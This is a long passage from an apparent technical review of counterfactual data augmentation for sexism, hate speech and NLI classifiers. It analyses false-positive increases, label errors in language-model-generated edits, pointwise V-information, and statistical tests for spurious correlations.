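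The second set, *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), contains 3,728 short test cases, mostly written from templates. Of its 29 tests, 18 cover different forms of hate and 11 cover harmless posts that closely resemble hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". Sen and colleagues used the whole set for hate speech and only the cases about women, 373 sexist and 136 harmless, for sexism.

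Classifiers had trouble with such posts even without counterfactual training data. Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models fine-tuned on existing hate speech datasets. One correctly classified only 21% of neutral statements that mention a group, such as "I live with two" followed by the group's name, and 27% of posts that quote hateful statements to condemn them. The other correctly classified 59% and 33%. The question is therefore whether counterfactual data makes this problem worse.

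Each cell in the table below gives the result for training on originals only, followed by the result with counterfactuals. The false negative rate is the share of harmful posts that the classifier misses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful posts caught and the share of harmless posts passed, so guessing gives 50%. It is calculated here from the two published error rates.

| Test | Classifier | False positives (%) | False negatives (%) | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy (%) |
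|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, identity subgroup | BERT | 16 → 37 | 64 → 33 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 60.0 → 65.0 |
| | Logistic regression | 19 → 29 | 71 → 56 | 0.51 → 0.56 | 55.0 → 57.5 |
| Hate speech, identity subgroup | BERT | 36 → 43 | 44 → 24 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 60.0 → 66.5 |
| | Logistic regression | 12 → 31 | 93 → 53 | 0.40 → 0.58 | 47.5 → 58.0 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 32 → 49 | 57 → 41 | 0.49 → 0.53 | 55.5 → 55.0 |
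| | Logistic regression | 32 → 60 | 65 → 32 | 0.44 → 0.53 | 51.5 → 54.0 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 24 → 8 | 35 → 13 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 70.5 → 89.5 |
| | Logistic regression | 45 → 50 | 47 → 28 | 0.52 → 0.61 | 54.0 → 61.0 |

False positives rose in seven of the eight comparisons. BERT's largest increase was on the sexism subgroup, where the share of harmless posts it flagged rose from 16% to 37%.

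### Why BERT improved on HateCheck

The exception is BERT's hate speech result on HateCheck, where false positives fell from 24% to 8%. Among the cases that only the classifier trained on originals got wrong, Sen and colleagues found friendly statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They suggest that the classifier trained with counterfactuals learned to handle such statements from the many edits to emotion words.

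The original posts were also unusual. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote many of them to fool an existing classifier, which presumably encouraged hate in friendly language and harmless posts in foul language. Consistent with this, in the logistic regression trained only on originals, "love" was the strongest predictor of hate and a common swear word was the strongest predictor of harmlessness. If BERT learned something similar, it would have flagged affectionate statements about minorities as hateful. Edits such as "It's wonderful having gay people round here" would then have corrected a fault that ordinary training data might not have produced.

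HateCheck is also less independent of this training data than an outside test should be. Vidgen and colleagues warn that in one round they advised their annotators about classifiers' weaknesses, many of which HateCheck also tests. They found only 21 entries in their dataset that match HateCheck cases apart from capital letters and punctuation, but the kinds of edit overlap much more. Their annotators made hateful posts harmless by changing the target, reversing the sentiment, negating the attack or quoting it, and HateCheck has harmless cases of all four types.

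Results from their own RoBERTa models are consistent with this. A model trained before the annotators had produced any edits correctly classified about 67% of HateCheck's harmless cases, and a model trained after two rounds with edits correctly classified about 93%. Those rounds also added new original posts, so the edits may not account for all of the improvement. BERT's improvement is good evidence that varied edits can fix the kinds of errors they cover, but weaker evidence about harmless posts in general.

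### Which edits caused the increase

Sen and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit by training classifiers on data in which 20% of the examples were construct-driven counterfactuals, construct-agnostic counterfactuals or an equal mix of the two. On HateCheck, BERT had the most false positives after training on construct-driven edits, for both sexism and hate speech. This was also true in the hate speech subgroup, but the sexism subgroup showed no clear ranking. For hate speech, the mix led to fewer false positives than construct-driven edits alone, and the F1 score was no lower.

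The paper shows these results only in charts, but it gives exact figures for in-domain posts that contain gender or identity words. The sexism figures are more useful because the hate speech test has only 40 harmless posts.

| Edits used for sexism | BERT, false positives | BERT, false negatives | Logistic regression, false positives | Logistic regression, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construct-driven | 29% | 14% | 35% | 28% |
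| Construct-agnostic | 27% | 13% | 23% | 28% |
| Mixture | 25% | 16% | 25% | 27% |

Logistic regression produced 12 points more false positives with construct-driven edits than with construct-agnostic ones, but missed the same share of sexist posts. The amount of edited data was equal, so only the kind of edit differed. For BERT, the gap in false positives was only two points, or about eight posts. The evidence against construct-driven edits is therefore stronger for logistic regression than for BERT, at least on the home data.

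The mixture's good results fit the explanation based on incomplete edits. If some edits replace "females" and others keep it but remove the prohibition, neither feature is enough on its own to predict the label. However, the benefit may come from harmless examples that contain the word rather than from variety itself.

### Were the classifiers just readier to flag posts?

False negatives fell in all eight comparisons in the main table. Lowering the score at which a classifier flags a post can catch more harmful posts, but it can also produce more false positives. The extra false positives might therefore reflect a lower cut-off rather than a poorer ability to distinguish sexism or hate speech from other posts.

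Balanced accuracy supports this objection, because it rose in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was BERT on HateCheck's sexism cases, where it fell from 55.5% to 55.0%. Macro F1 improved there, but 73% of those cases are sexist, so a classifier can raise its macro F1 by flagging more cases, sexist or not.

A fairer comparison would lower the baseline classifier's cut-off until it missed no more harmful posts than the classifier trained with counterfactuals, and then compare their false positives. Sen and colleagues do not publish the scores needed to do this, but a standard model from signal detection theory gives an estimate. Assume that a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution for each label, with equal spread. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is then

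*d* = Φ⁻¹(1 − FNR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR),

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the operator moves the cut-off so that the false negative rate becomes FNR′, the false positive rate becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FNR′) − *d*).

| BERT test | False positives with counterfactuals | Estimate for the baseline at the same false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
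| Sexism, identity subgroup | 37% | 42% |
| Hate speech, identity subgroup | 43% | 58% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 49% | 47% |
| Sexism, home posts with gender words | 41% | 34% |

On the identity subgroups, the baseline would have done worse than the classifier trained with counterfactuals. On HateCheck's sexism cases, the two perform about equally. A change of cut-off could therefore explain the whole increase in false positives on these outside tests.

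It can't account for all of the increase on the home data. BERT's false positives there rose from 21% to 41%, and about seven points of that rise remain after the adjustment. The logistic regression result is clearer and doesn't depend on the normal model. Its false positives rose from 24% to 44% while its false negatives stayed at 26%. Some of this loss may have come from replacing half of the original harmless posts, which left the classifier with fewer examples of ordinary ones.

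Even if the cut-off explains the increase, the false positives still matter to anyone who deploys the classifier without adjusting the cut-off. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts containing gender words are sexist. At BERT's error rates on this subgroup, the model trained with counterfactuals would catch 67 sexist posts instead of 36, but would also flag 3,663 non-sexist posts instead of 1,584.

### Posts that don't mention a group

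A subgroup in which every post contains a gender word is poorly suited to showing whether the classifier gave more weight to gender words or became more likely to flag posts in general. Adding weight to gender words tends to raise the scores of all these posts, which has much the same effect as lowering the cut-off. We can distinguish the two explanations only by looking at posts without gender words, because a classifier that had become more likely to flag posts in general would flag more of those too.

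Sen and colleagues don't report false positives for these posts, but their two papers contain enough information to estimate them. The 2021 paper gives F1 scores for the full outside test sets, from which one can recover the overall error rates. The 2022 paper gives the error rates for the posts with listed words, and subtracting their errors leaves those for the remaining posts. These are BERT's false positive rates before and after the change in training data:

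| Task | Posts with a listed word | Posts without one (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 16% → 37% | 6% → 9% |
| Hate speech | 36% → 43% | 31% → 22% |

The estimates assume that both papers describe the same classifiers, as their matching settings and training times suggest. Rounding in the published scores could change an estimate by up to about nine points. Even with the least favourable rounding, false positives rose more for posts with listed words than for posts without them.

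The classifiers became more likely to flag posts mainly when those posts mentioned a gender or an identity group, which supports Sen and colleagues' interpretation. The hate speech classifier may have become less likely to flag other posts. Raising the cut-off for all posts would reduce false positives, but harmless posts about women and minorities would still be flagged more often than other harmless posts.

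### Whether this counts as a spurious correlation

Changing "females" to "AI" in the post about sport changes the correct label, so "females" is not a spurious feature under Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's causal definition. Sen and colleagues accept this and describe the problem as over-reliance on a core feature.

The definition based on whether a correlation holds elsewhere gives a less comfortable answer. The sizes of the test sets show how often the listed words appear with each label:

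| Data | Harmful posts with a listed word | Harmless posts with one |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, home | 94% | 56% |
| Sexism, outside | 72% | 58% |
| Hate speech, outside | 50% | 50% |

For sexism, the gap shrinks from 38 points on the home data to 14 on the outside data. In the outside hate speech data, posts that contain an identity word from the list are no more or less likely to be hateful than posts that don't. One possible reason is that many datasets come from keyword searches, as Vidgen and colleagues note, and a search for posts about immigrants will find harmless ones too.

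The two definitions conflict because they treat a word as a single feature. A post is sexist or hateful because it both mentions a group and attacks it, and that combination should predict the label in any dataset. The group's name is a necessary part of many such posts, but a classifier that treats it as sufficient fails when people discuss the group for other reasons. In that sense the correlation between the name and the label is spurious even though the word is relevant, much like the link between "don't" and contradiction in He's example about dogs and cats. Hiding gender and identity words from the classifier would be a poor solution, because the classifier needs them to recognise the attack.

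### Later work

A limited search found no direct replication of the 2022 experiment, so it is unclear how far its results apply beyond BERT and logistic regression. In their 2023 study of RoBERTa, Sen and colleagues found that the classifier learned more easily from human-written and machine-written edits that added identity words to make a post hateful, and they warn that this could increase false positives. But they measured overall performance with macro F1, which doesn't show whether false positives increased.

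*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) provides similar pairs of hateful and harmless cases in ten languages, so researchers could now repeat the test outside English.

*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a different kind of counterfactual, which replaces the name of one social group with another while keeping the meaning of the post, to make a classifier more accurate and fairer. These edits don't change the label, so they address unequal treatment of different groups. They wouldn't necessarily stop a classifier from treating the mention of any group as a sign of hate, because a hateful post about one group becomes a hateful post about another.

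## Counterfactuals written by language models

People wrote the edits in the previous sections, and other people often checked the new labels. A language model can write thousands of edits cheaply, so it is tempting to skip that check. For their 2023 study of sexism and hate speech, Sen and colleagues paid $162.22 for ChatGPT to write three edits of each of about 13,500 posts and label more than 100,000 test posts. Skipping the check adds the risk that an edit leaves the correct label unchanged but enters the training set with the opposite label.

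### When the label changes but the meaning doesn't

One original post, "Men are more willing to take risks than women", is labeled "sexist" because it states a stereotype. Flan-T5 changed "more" to "less", which only reversed the stereotype, but Sen and colleagues assumed that every edit had worked, so the new post became a non-sexist training example. Because the two posts differ only in that word, a classifier has to treat "more" as a sign of sexism and "less" as a sign of its absence to fit both labels. Flan-T5 made the same change to "Women are more gentle than men".

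Joshi and He's linear model shows what such failures do to the other features. Suppose that a share *f* of the edits leave the robust features where they were. Among these edits, the covariance of the robust features with the new label is −*μ*ᵣ, whereas among ideal edits it is *μ*ᵣ. With equal numbers of seeds and edits, the covariance in the whole training set is

½[*μ*ᵣ + (1 − *f*)*μ*ᵣ − *fμ*ᵣ] = (1 − *f*)*μ*ᵣ.

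If half of the edits fail, the robust features lose half of their covariance with the label. Spurious features that the edits don't change still lose all of theirs, because the label flips even when an edit fails. Checking only whether "horror" and "romantic" had stopped predicting sentiment would therefore show the same improvement from bad edits as from good ones.

Counterfactuals generated before ChatGPT could also add spurious correlations. *NeuroCounterfactuals* includes examples from an earlier program that replaced words with their antonyms. One scathing review said it was "amazing" that the film-makers had the guts to call their film *Wuthering Heights*. The program changed "amazing" to "unimpressive". The review was still negative, but its intended new label was positive, so training on the pair would associate "amazing" with bad reviews and "unimpressive" with good ones.

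### Human editors and three generators

Sen and colleagues compared existing human edits with edits from three language models. Polyjuice, a version of the 2019 model GPT-2, rewrites sentences in set ways, such as negating them or replacing words, without aiming for a particular label. The other two, Flan-T5 and ChatGPT, received nearly the same instructions as the human editors.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa on six kinds of training set: originals only, originals with edits from one of the four sources, and originals with a mixture of human and machine edits. All the training sets for a task were the same size. As in their earlier work, edits made up half of the hate speech data and a quarter of the sexism data. They trained each version five times and tested it on HateCheck and on datasets from other sources, three for sexism and four for hate speech.

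On average across these tests, human edits gave the best fine-tuned classifier for hate speech, and the mixture gave the best one for sexism. ChatGPT's edits ranked next after the human ones, and those from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice did poorly. The mixture's lead over human edits is less certain than the other results because the published significance tests compare the mixture only with ChatGPT's edits, and even that difference was not significant in one of the five runs.

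The comparison also favours the human edits, because earlier researchers had already removed the invalid ones. Sen and colleagues kept nearly every machine edit that differed from its original, to test full automation. Two of them then labelled 100 edits from each generator for each task without looking at the originals. They found that 57% of the machine edits for sexism and 70% of those for hate speech had not changed the label. For ChatGPT alone, the figures were 14% and 42%, which implies about 79% and 84% for the other two generators combined.

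The next table compares the size of the edits. Edit distance is the average number of tokens (words or punctuation marks) that an editor added, removed or replaced. Similarity compares numerical representations of the meanings of the original and edited texts, and is 1 when the texts are identical.

| Editor | Edit distance, sexism | Edit distance, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
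|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Sen and colleagues conclude that the generators change either too much or too little. That fits the hate speech figures, but for sexism, Flan-T5 changed only slightly more tokens than people did, so its failures there must come mainly from changing the wrong words.

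If the hand-checked samples are representative, ChatGPT's failures put wrong labels on 3.5% of the sexism training data and 21% of the hate speech data. This may be why its edits came closer to matching human edits for sexism than for hate speech.

### Finding wrong labels with pointwise V-information

Sen and colleagues also looked for bad edits with a measure from Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. Here *V* is a family of models, such as all the classifiers that fine-tuning could produce from RoBERTa. The measure, called pointwise *V*-information or PVI, is the amount of information about the label that such a model can extract from one text. Computing it takes two fine-tuned models. One, *g*′, trains on the texts and their labels. The other, *g*, trains on the same labels with an empty text each time, so it can learn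 only how common each label is. For a text *x* with label *y*,

PVI(*x* → *y*) = −log₂ *g*[∅](*y*) + log₂ *g*′[*x*](*y*),

where *g*[∅](*y*) and *g*′[*x*](*y*) are the probabilities that the two models give to that label.

If both labels are equally common, *g* gives each a probability of 0.5. A text that raises the probability of its label to 0.9 has a PVI of log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. The maximum is 1 bit, when the model gives the label a probability of 1. PVI is negative when the model gives the label a lower probability with the text than without it. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring examples in SNLI, and in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, were mislabeled.

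The edited sentence about men being less willing to take risks has a PVI of −1.91, the lowest of any sexism edit. By the formula, this means the classifier gave "non-sexist" a probability of about 13%. For hate speech, four of the five lowest-scoring edits were refusals. Asked to make a harmless post hateful, ChatGPT had replied that it couldn't, often with advice about kindness and respect. Sen and colleagues had removed replies containing "As a language model", but these refusals were worded differently, so they stayed in the training data as examples of hate speech. The lowest-scoring refusal has a PVI of −4.38, which means the classifier gave "hate speech" a probability of about 2%.

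However, PVI measures how well a label fits what the classifier has learned, and the classifier can be wrong. One edit changed "women sportscasters bug me" to "women sportscasters don't bug me". The new sentence arguably deserves its "non-sexist" label, but it has the fifth-lowest PVI for sexism. A classifier that relied heavily on the word "women" would produce a low score like this.

The opposite error appears among the edits with the highest scores. ChatGPT turned "corona is a cancer on the world" into a sentence calling corona a "filthy disease", with the label "hate". Insulting a virus is not hate speech, yet this edit is among the five easiest in the hate speech data. The other four are about people, and ChatGPT added "filthy" to all of them. If it did this often, the word would become an editing trace that predicts the label, and the resulting mistakes would get high PVI scores and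 look like good data.

### Edits that are easy to learn from

Sen and colleagues used linear regression to find what made edits easy or hard for the classifier. They analyzed 498 edits for sexism and 4,606 for hate speech. Each coefficient is the difference in PVI associated with one property of the edits, with the other measured properties held constant.

For sexism, removing a gender word raised PVI by 0.14 bits and adding one lowered it by 0.25. The researchers suggest that removing the word means the post is no longer about sexism, and that adding one often leaves the post sexist. In one of the easiest examples, ChatGPT replaced "Women" with "Individuals" in a sentence about being patient and not pushing too hard for change.

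Filtering edits by PVI would remove many wrong labels, but it would also tend to select edits that delete gender words over harmless sentences that keep them and help prevent false positives. Sen and colleagues suggest optimizing prompts for such scores, which would carry the same risk.

For hate speech, adding an identity word to make a post hateful was associated with an extra 0.099 bits. The researchers base their warning about false positives on this effect, but it is modest. Identity-word additions in general have a coefficient of −0.046 in the regression, so the net figure for hateful edits is about 0.05 bits. The paper is also ambiguous about how the researchers coded the labels, and with the opposite coding the extra 0.099 bits would apply to harmless edits instead.

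High PVI was not a sign of useful training data either. ChatGPT's hate speech edits had a PVI 0.06 bits higher than human edits, meaning they were easier to learn, but the classifier trained on human edits did better on outside data.

### How often newer models change the label

For *Truth or Twist?* (2025), Wang and colleagues asked people to judge edits by five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama3 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used two prompting methods and three datasets: AG News (news stories sorted into four topics), SST2 (short pieces of film reviews) and SNLI. For each combination of model, method and dataset, at least two people labelled each of 45 edits. The researchers counted an edit as successful if the chosen label differed from the original's.

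The success rate ranged from 62% to 87% for news and from 42% to 73% for film reviews, and was 100% for SNLI. Larger models were not consistently better. Llama3-70B did worse than Llama3-8B on news and film reviews with both methods, although the samples of 45 were small.

These figures probably don't measure true label changes very accurately. An edit counted as a success even if its new label wasn't the intended one. With four topics, annotators choosing at random would report a change 75% of the time, about the same as the average for news. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so they weren't choosing at random, but careless answers could have raised the rate. A 100% success rate on the SNLI edits is also hard to believe. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that inserted keywords strongly influenced the annotators.

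Using another model as the judge does not solve the problem. Even the best judge's success rates differed from those of human judges by 22.8 percentage points on average, and were higher on some tasks and lower on others. When Llama3-70B made the edits with one of the methods, BERT gave a new label to 46% of the news stories, compared with 64% for people. For film reviews, the figures were 79% for BERT and 42% for people.

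A judge model can mislabel a counterfactual, as it did with one edited news story. In the original, the pitcher Randy Johnson struck out 14 batters as the Arizona Diamondbacks beat the New York Mets. To turn it into business news, Llama3-70B had him strike out 14 "deals" and moved the team's losing streak to the stock market. The edited story is still recognisably about baseball, but the judge model classified it as business. Training on that pair would lead a classifier to give a few financial words more weight than everything else in a story.

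Later studies measured whether edits changed a classifier's prediction, which is easier to automate but doesn't show whether the correct label changed. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang and colleagues found that English edits by Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.3-70B changed the prediction in 43% to 51% of NLI examples and 87% to 92% of examples from a seven-topic dataset. The models often changed similar words in English, German and Spanish, so editing in several European languages may add less variety than it seems to.

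Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, raised the success rate by letting the generator try again. After each attempt, a classifier labels the edit. If it doesn't give the target label, the generator receives feedback and revises the text, and the process stops at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that influenced it most, or the generator's own written criticism. The next table compares a single prompt with repeated attempts using written criticism, and gives the percentage of edits that changed BERT's prediction:

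| Generator | Method | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, edited hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | Single prompt | 58.5 | 30.8 | 40.4 |
| | Repeated attempts | 98.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Single prompt | 68.4 | 16.4 | 52.4 |
| | Repeated attempts | 98.0 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama3.3-70B | Single prompt | 92.4 | 41.6 | 53.4 |
| | Repeated attempts | 99.6 | 90.0 | 68.0 |

The changes were not always small. With repeated attempts instead of a single prompt, the similarity of Llama3.3-70B's news stories to the originals fell from 0.71 to 0.53, although for film reviews it rose slightly.

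The generators in these three studies are openly available models with at most 70 billion parameters. Stronger models have appeared since, and their edits may change the correct label more reliably.

### Correct labels and new correlations

A perfect success rate would prevent wrong labels but not the other problems. People had checked the labels of the SNLI edits, and negation still became a stronger cue.

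Repeated attempts could make spurious correlations worse. The process in *iFlip* stops when the classifier changes its prediction, so it favours edits that use whatever the classifier already relies on. If the classifier labels stories containing "stock market" as business, adding those words to a baseball report ends the search. Wang and colleagues report that training on their edits improved accuracy on both original and human-edited test sets. That is evidence of a general benefit, but it doesn't show whether a particular word became more predictive.

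The results in *Truth or Twist?* also suggest that ordinary test accuracy can be misleading. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on 500 original news stories, with and without edits by Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-14B. Seven judge models each labelled the edits, giving 14 versions of the training data with edits. In all 14, accuracy rose on ordinary stories, from 76.6% to between 80.3% and 88.1%, but fell on edited stories with human labels, from 30.7% to between 24.7% and 29.1%. The drops are small, and the gains may come partly from having more training examples, since the baseline had no extra data in place of the edits. Still, a researcher who tested only on ordinary stories would have missed the drops.

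*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) is the study that deals most directly with known correlations. The method starts with pairs of words that strongly predict a label in SNLI, such as "nobody is", which appears only in contradictions. For each example, gpt-5-mini rewrites the premise to fit a new label and leaves the hypothesis unchanged. The result enters the dataset only if it passes checks by both gpt-5-mini and gemini-2.5-flash.

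Each hypothesis now appears once with its old label and once with a new one, so the share of contradictions among hypotheses with "nobody is" falls from 100% to 50%. Román Jaimes treats 50% as chance, although SNLI has three labels. The new label for a contradiction is always "entailment", so a hypothesis with "nobody is" is still never neutral. Removing the cue completely would require a second edit labeled neutral.

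Fine-tuning a small classifier, ELECTRA-Small, on these pairs and an equal amount of ordinary SNLI data raised the share of test pairs it got entirely right from 63.5% to 81.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. But gpt-5-mini wrote both the training and test pairs from the same prompt, so the classifier could have improved partly by learning how gpt-5-mini writes.

One reason to suspect that the new premises contain cues of their own is word overlap. The prompt requires an entailing premise to explicitly confirm the details in the hypothesis, and the easiest way to do that is to repeat the hypothesis's words. For the hypothesis "A tall human standing", for example, gpt-5-mini added "tall" to the premise. If it usually does this, its edits strengthen the correlation between overlap and entailment that Joshi and He found in human edits.

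The second is the choice of new labels. Entailments become contradictions, contradictions become entailments, and neutral examples become one or the other, so no edited premise has the label "neutral". If gpt-5-mini's style is recognisable, a classifier can rule out "neutral" whenever it detects an edit. This would happen even if every edit were correct and both judges were always right. A classifier trained on the premises alone could reveal such a cue, but Román Jaimes reports only the equivalent test for hypotheses.

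## How to find new correlations before a model is deployed

Correct labels don't rule out new correlations, so whoever builds a counterfactual dataset has to look for them separately. Counting words needs only the data and takes minutes. Training small classifiers on part of each text takes longer, and comparing finished models takes longest. Working in that order makes sense because the faster tests show which features to examine in the slower ones.

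### Counting labels for each feature

A program counts how often each word appears with each label in the seeds, in the edits and in the two combined. The same count works for any other feature a program can detect, such as quotation marks, length or overlap with the premise.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, who also devised the word model described earlier, give a test for whether a count could be due to chance. If a word appears in *n* examples and a share *p̂* of them have a certain label, then

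*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

where *p*₀ is the share to expect if the word and the label are unrelated. With equally common labels, *p*₀ is 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for three. The result is the distance from *p*₀ in standard errors.

This example uses the negation figures from Joshi and He. It assumes that each set has 200 hypotheses with a negation word (200 is not a published number) and that the 66% describes only the edits.

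| Hypotheses with a negation word | Number | Contradictions | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 200 | 52% | 5.6 |
| Edits | 200 | 66% | 9.8 |
| Combined | 400 | 59% | 10.9 |
| Edits compared with seeds | | +14 points | 2.9 |

The last row is the gap between the two shares divided by the gap's standard error, √(0.52 × 0.48/200 + 0.66 × 0.34/200). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about four times in 1,000.

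That row is the most important to check, because *z* for the combined set can rise from the set's larger size alone. If the share had stayed at 52%, doubling the number of examples would still have raised *z* from 5.6 to 7.9.

The target for the edits alone should also be lower than one third. The earlier calculation for rewritten premises gives 24%, which brings the share in the combined set down to exactly one third when every seed has two edits. A share of 33% among the edits would leave some of the old correlation in the combined set.

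The assumption of 200 examples is generous, because a dataset with 1,700 seeds would need a negation word in 12% of its hypotheses to supply that many. With 50 examples in each set and the same shares, *z* for the difference would be only 1.4, so a serious shift can go unnoticed in a small dataset. In a large dataset, even a small deviation can produce a high *z*. A word that appears in 100,000 examples reaches *z* = 6.7 when its share is one percentage point above one third.

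Recording the share and the frequency along with *z* is therefore useful. If editors double the number of negated hypotheses without changing their mix of labels, the share stays the same, but a classifier can now use the word to predict the labels of twice as many examples.

The formula also assumes that examples are independent, but the edits of one seed share most of their words. Repeatedly resampling whole families (a seed and all its edits) and recalculating the gap each time gives a safer margin of error.

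A word can have a high *z* without being spurious. In film reviews, "awful" will rightly be near the top of the list. Words that drop off the list after editing are also worth checking, since a word like "realistic" may be a robust feature that editors neglected.

### What the test found in existing datasets

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to all 28,000 words in SNLI and found far more deviations than earlier methods would suggest. Earlier researchers had ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio of *p̂* to the label's overall share. When the labels are equally common, this ranks words by *p̂* alone, regardless of how often they appear. The *z*-statistic also picks out common words that are slightly correlated with one label, such as "for" and "to" with neutral, and "there" and "near" with entailment.

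To test whether such words affect a classifier, Gardner and colleagues used ALBERT, a compact version of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. They gave it one word at a time, with the other sentence blank, and compared the 50 words with the highest *z* for each label with the 50 lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-*z* words than for the low-*z* words, by an average of 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. The researchers caution that one-word inputs are unnatural, so a model may treat the words differently in context.

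Another task was to decide whether a phrase belongs to a verb ("ate spaghetti with forks") or a noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"). Many combinations of verb and preposition were above or close to the threshold for a significant correlation. Some of these correlations reflect real grammar. After "have", for example, a phrase with "of" nearly always belongs to the noun. Someone who knows the subject has to judge which correlations are grammar and which are artefacts.

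To find strong cues, Román Jaimes scores each word pair by multiplying the logarithm of its frequency with a label by the logarithm of *p̂*/*p*₀. In SNLI, each of the 15 pairs that scored highest for contradiction had that label in more than 85% of its examples. The standard score uses the raw frequency instead of its logarithm, and its top 15 were mostly common word pairs with little predictive power. The new score is useful for a first look, but it has no cut-off for ruling out chance and will tend to miss weak correlations like those of "for" and "to".

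### Classifiers that see only part of the text

A classifier trained on part of each text can find patterns that are spread over many words. If it predicts the label better than chance from a part that shouldn't be enough to determine it, that part contains a shortcut. The score doesn't show whether a model that sees the whole text will use the shortcut.

In NLI, the usual choice is the hypothesis alone. Kaushik and colleagues trained such classifiers on several mixtures and obtained these accuracies:

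| Training data | Originals | Rewritten premises | Rewritten hypotheses | All edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals (8,300) | 60.2 | 20.5 | 46.6 | 33.6 |
| Originals and edits (8,300) | 44.0 | 25.8 | 43.2 | 34.5 |
| Edits only (6,600) | 32.4 | 35.1 | 33.4 | 34.2 |
| Always choosing the most common label | 34.7 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |

Each kind of edit needs its own score, because an average can hide what a classifier learned from the hypothesis. All the scores in the last column look like guessing, but the 34.5% for the mixture is an average of 25.8% on rewritten premises, where the old cues point to the wrong label, and 43.2% on rewritten hypotheses, where the classifier beat guessing by almost nine points.

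The classifier trained only on edits did no better than guessing on any test, even though negation had become a stronger cue. A rare cue hardly affects overall accuracy. If 4% of hypotheses contained a negation word (an assumed figure), and using that word raised accuracy on them from 33% to 66%, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.04 × (66 − 33), or about 1.3 points. Word counts are better at finding rare cues.

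Testing whether the premise alone predicts the label would be an even more useful way to find new correlations. SNLI's writers wrote one hypothesis per label for every premise, so the premise originally gave no information about the label. If the premise predicts the label after editing, that correlation must be new.

The word lists that Kaushik and colleagues published suggest such a cue. When editors rewrote a premise to make a pair neutral, "person", "people", "near" and "something" were among the words they inserted most often, whatever the pair's original label. None of these words is among the top insertions for any other kind of premise revision. This makes sense because replacing "woman" with "person" removes evidence about the woman. The lists don't include counts, so the cue may be weak, but a classifier trained on premises would measure its strength.

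A third version uses only the words that editors inserted. In NLI, these words shouldn't reveal the label without the other sentence, so high accuracy suggests a spurious correlation. In sentiment analysis, high accuracy is expected because editors replace words like "excellent" with "awful", so it matters more how many different words the accuracy depends on. If accuracy falls sharply when the program leaves out "not", the editors relied on inserting that one word.

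I found no published result for inserted words alone, but Kaushik and colleagues ran roughly the opposite test. They deleted the edited spans from the original reviews and trained classifiers on what remained. When tested on complete reviews, an SVM scored 57.8%, a simple word-probability model called naive Bayes scored 59.1%, and a small neural network scored 60.2%. This suggests that the text editors left alone held a modest amount of information about the label. BERT scored 49.2%, possibly because of the gaps in its training reviews.

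### Telling edited texts from originals

This test trains a classifier to label texts as edited or original. When Kaushik and colleagues ran it, BERT reached 77.3% accuracy on film reviews but stayed close to the majority baseline on SNLI. On the reviews, where guessing would give 50%, an SVM reached 67.4% and naive Bayes 69.2%. Since these two simpler classifiers use only word frequencies, part of the trace left by editing must lie in the choice of words, where a simple count can find it.

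*Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) applied a method that scores phrases to the same reviews. It compared the phrases that marked a review as revised with the words that editors had changed, and examined whether the difference between original and revised reviews matters.

To find out how the trace relates to the label, a researcher can use the classifier to score how edited each text looks, then compare the average scores for the labels. If one label has a higher average, the trace is a shortcut. Even if the averages match, a full model might combine the trace with an old cue such as genre, so this check isn't enough on its own.

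Plain accuracy can also mislead when edits outnumber originals. On SNLI, the SVM scored 46.6% and 51.0%, well below the 66.7% from always answering "edited", but those figures don't show how well it ranked the texts. Weighting originals and edits equally avoids this problem. A low score applies only to the classifier that produced it, and a stronger model may detect traces that BERT did not detect in 2019.

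### Comparing the trained model with a control

The data tests can't show what a full model learned. That requires comparing the model with a control that has the same architecture and settings but was trained on an equal number of unedited examples. Both models should be trained several times, each time on a fresh sample of training data. A single comparison can easily mislead: Joshi and He's results for lexical edits changed from harm to benefit when they drew five samples.

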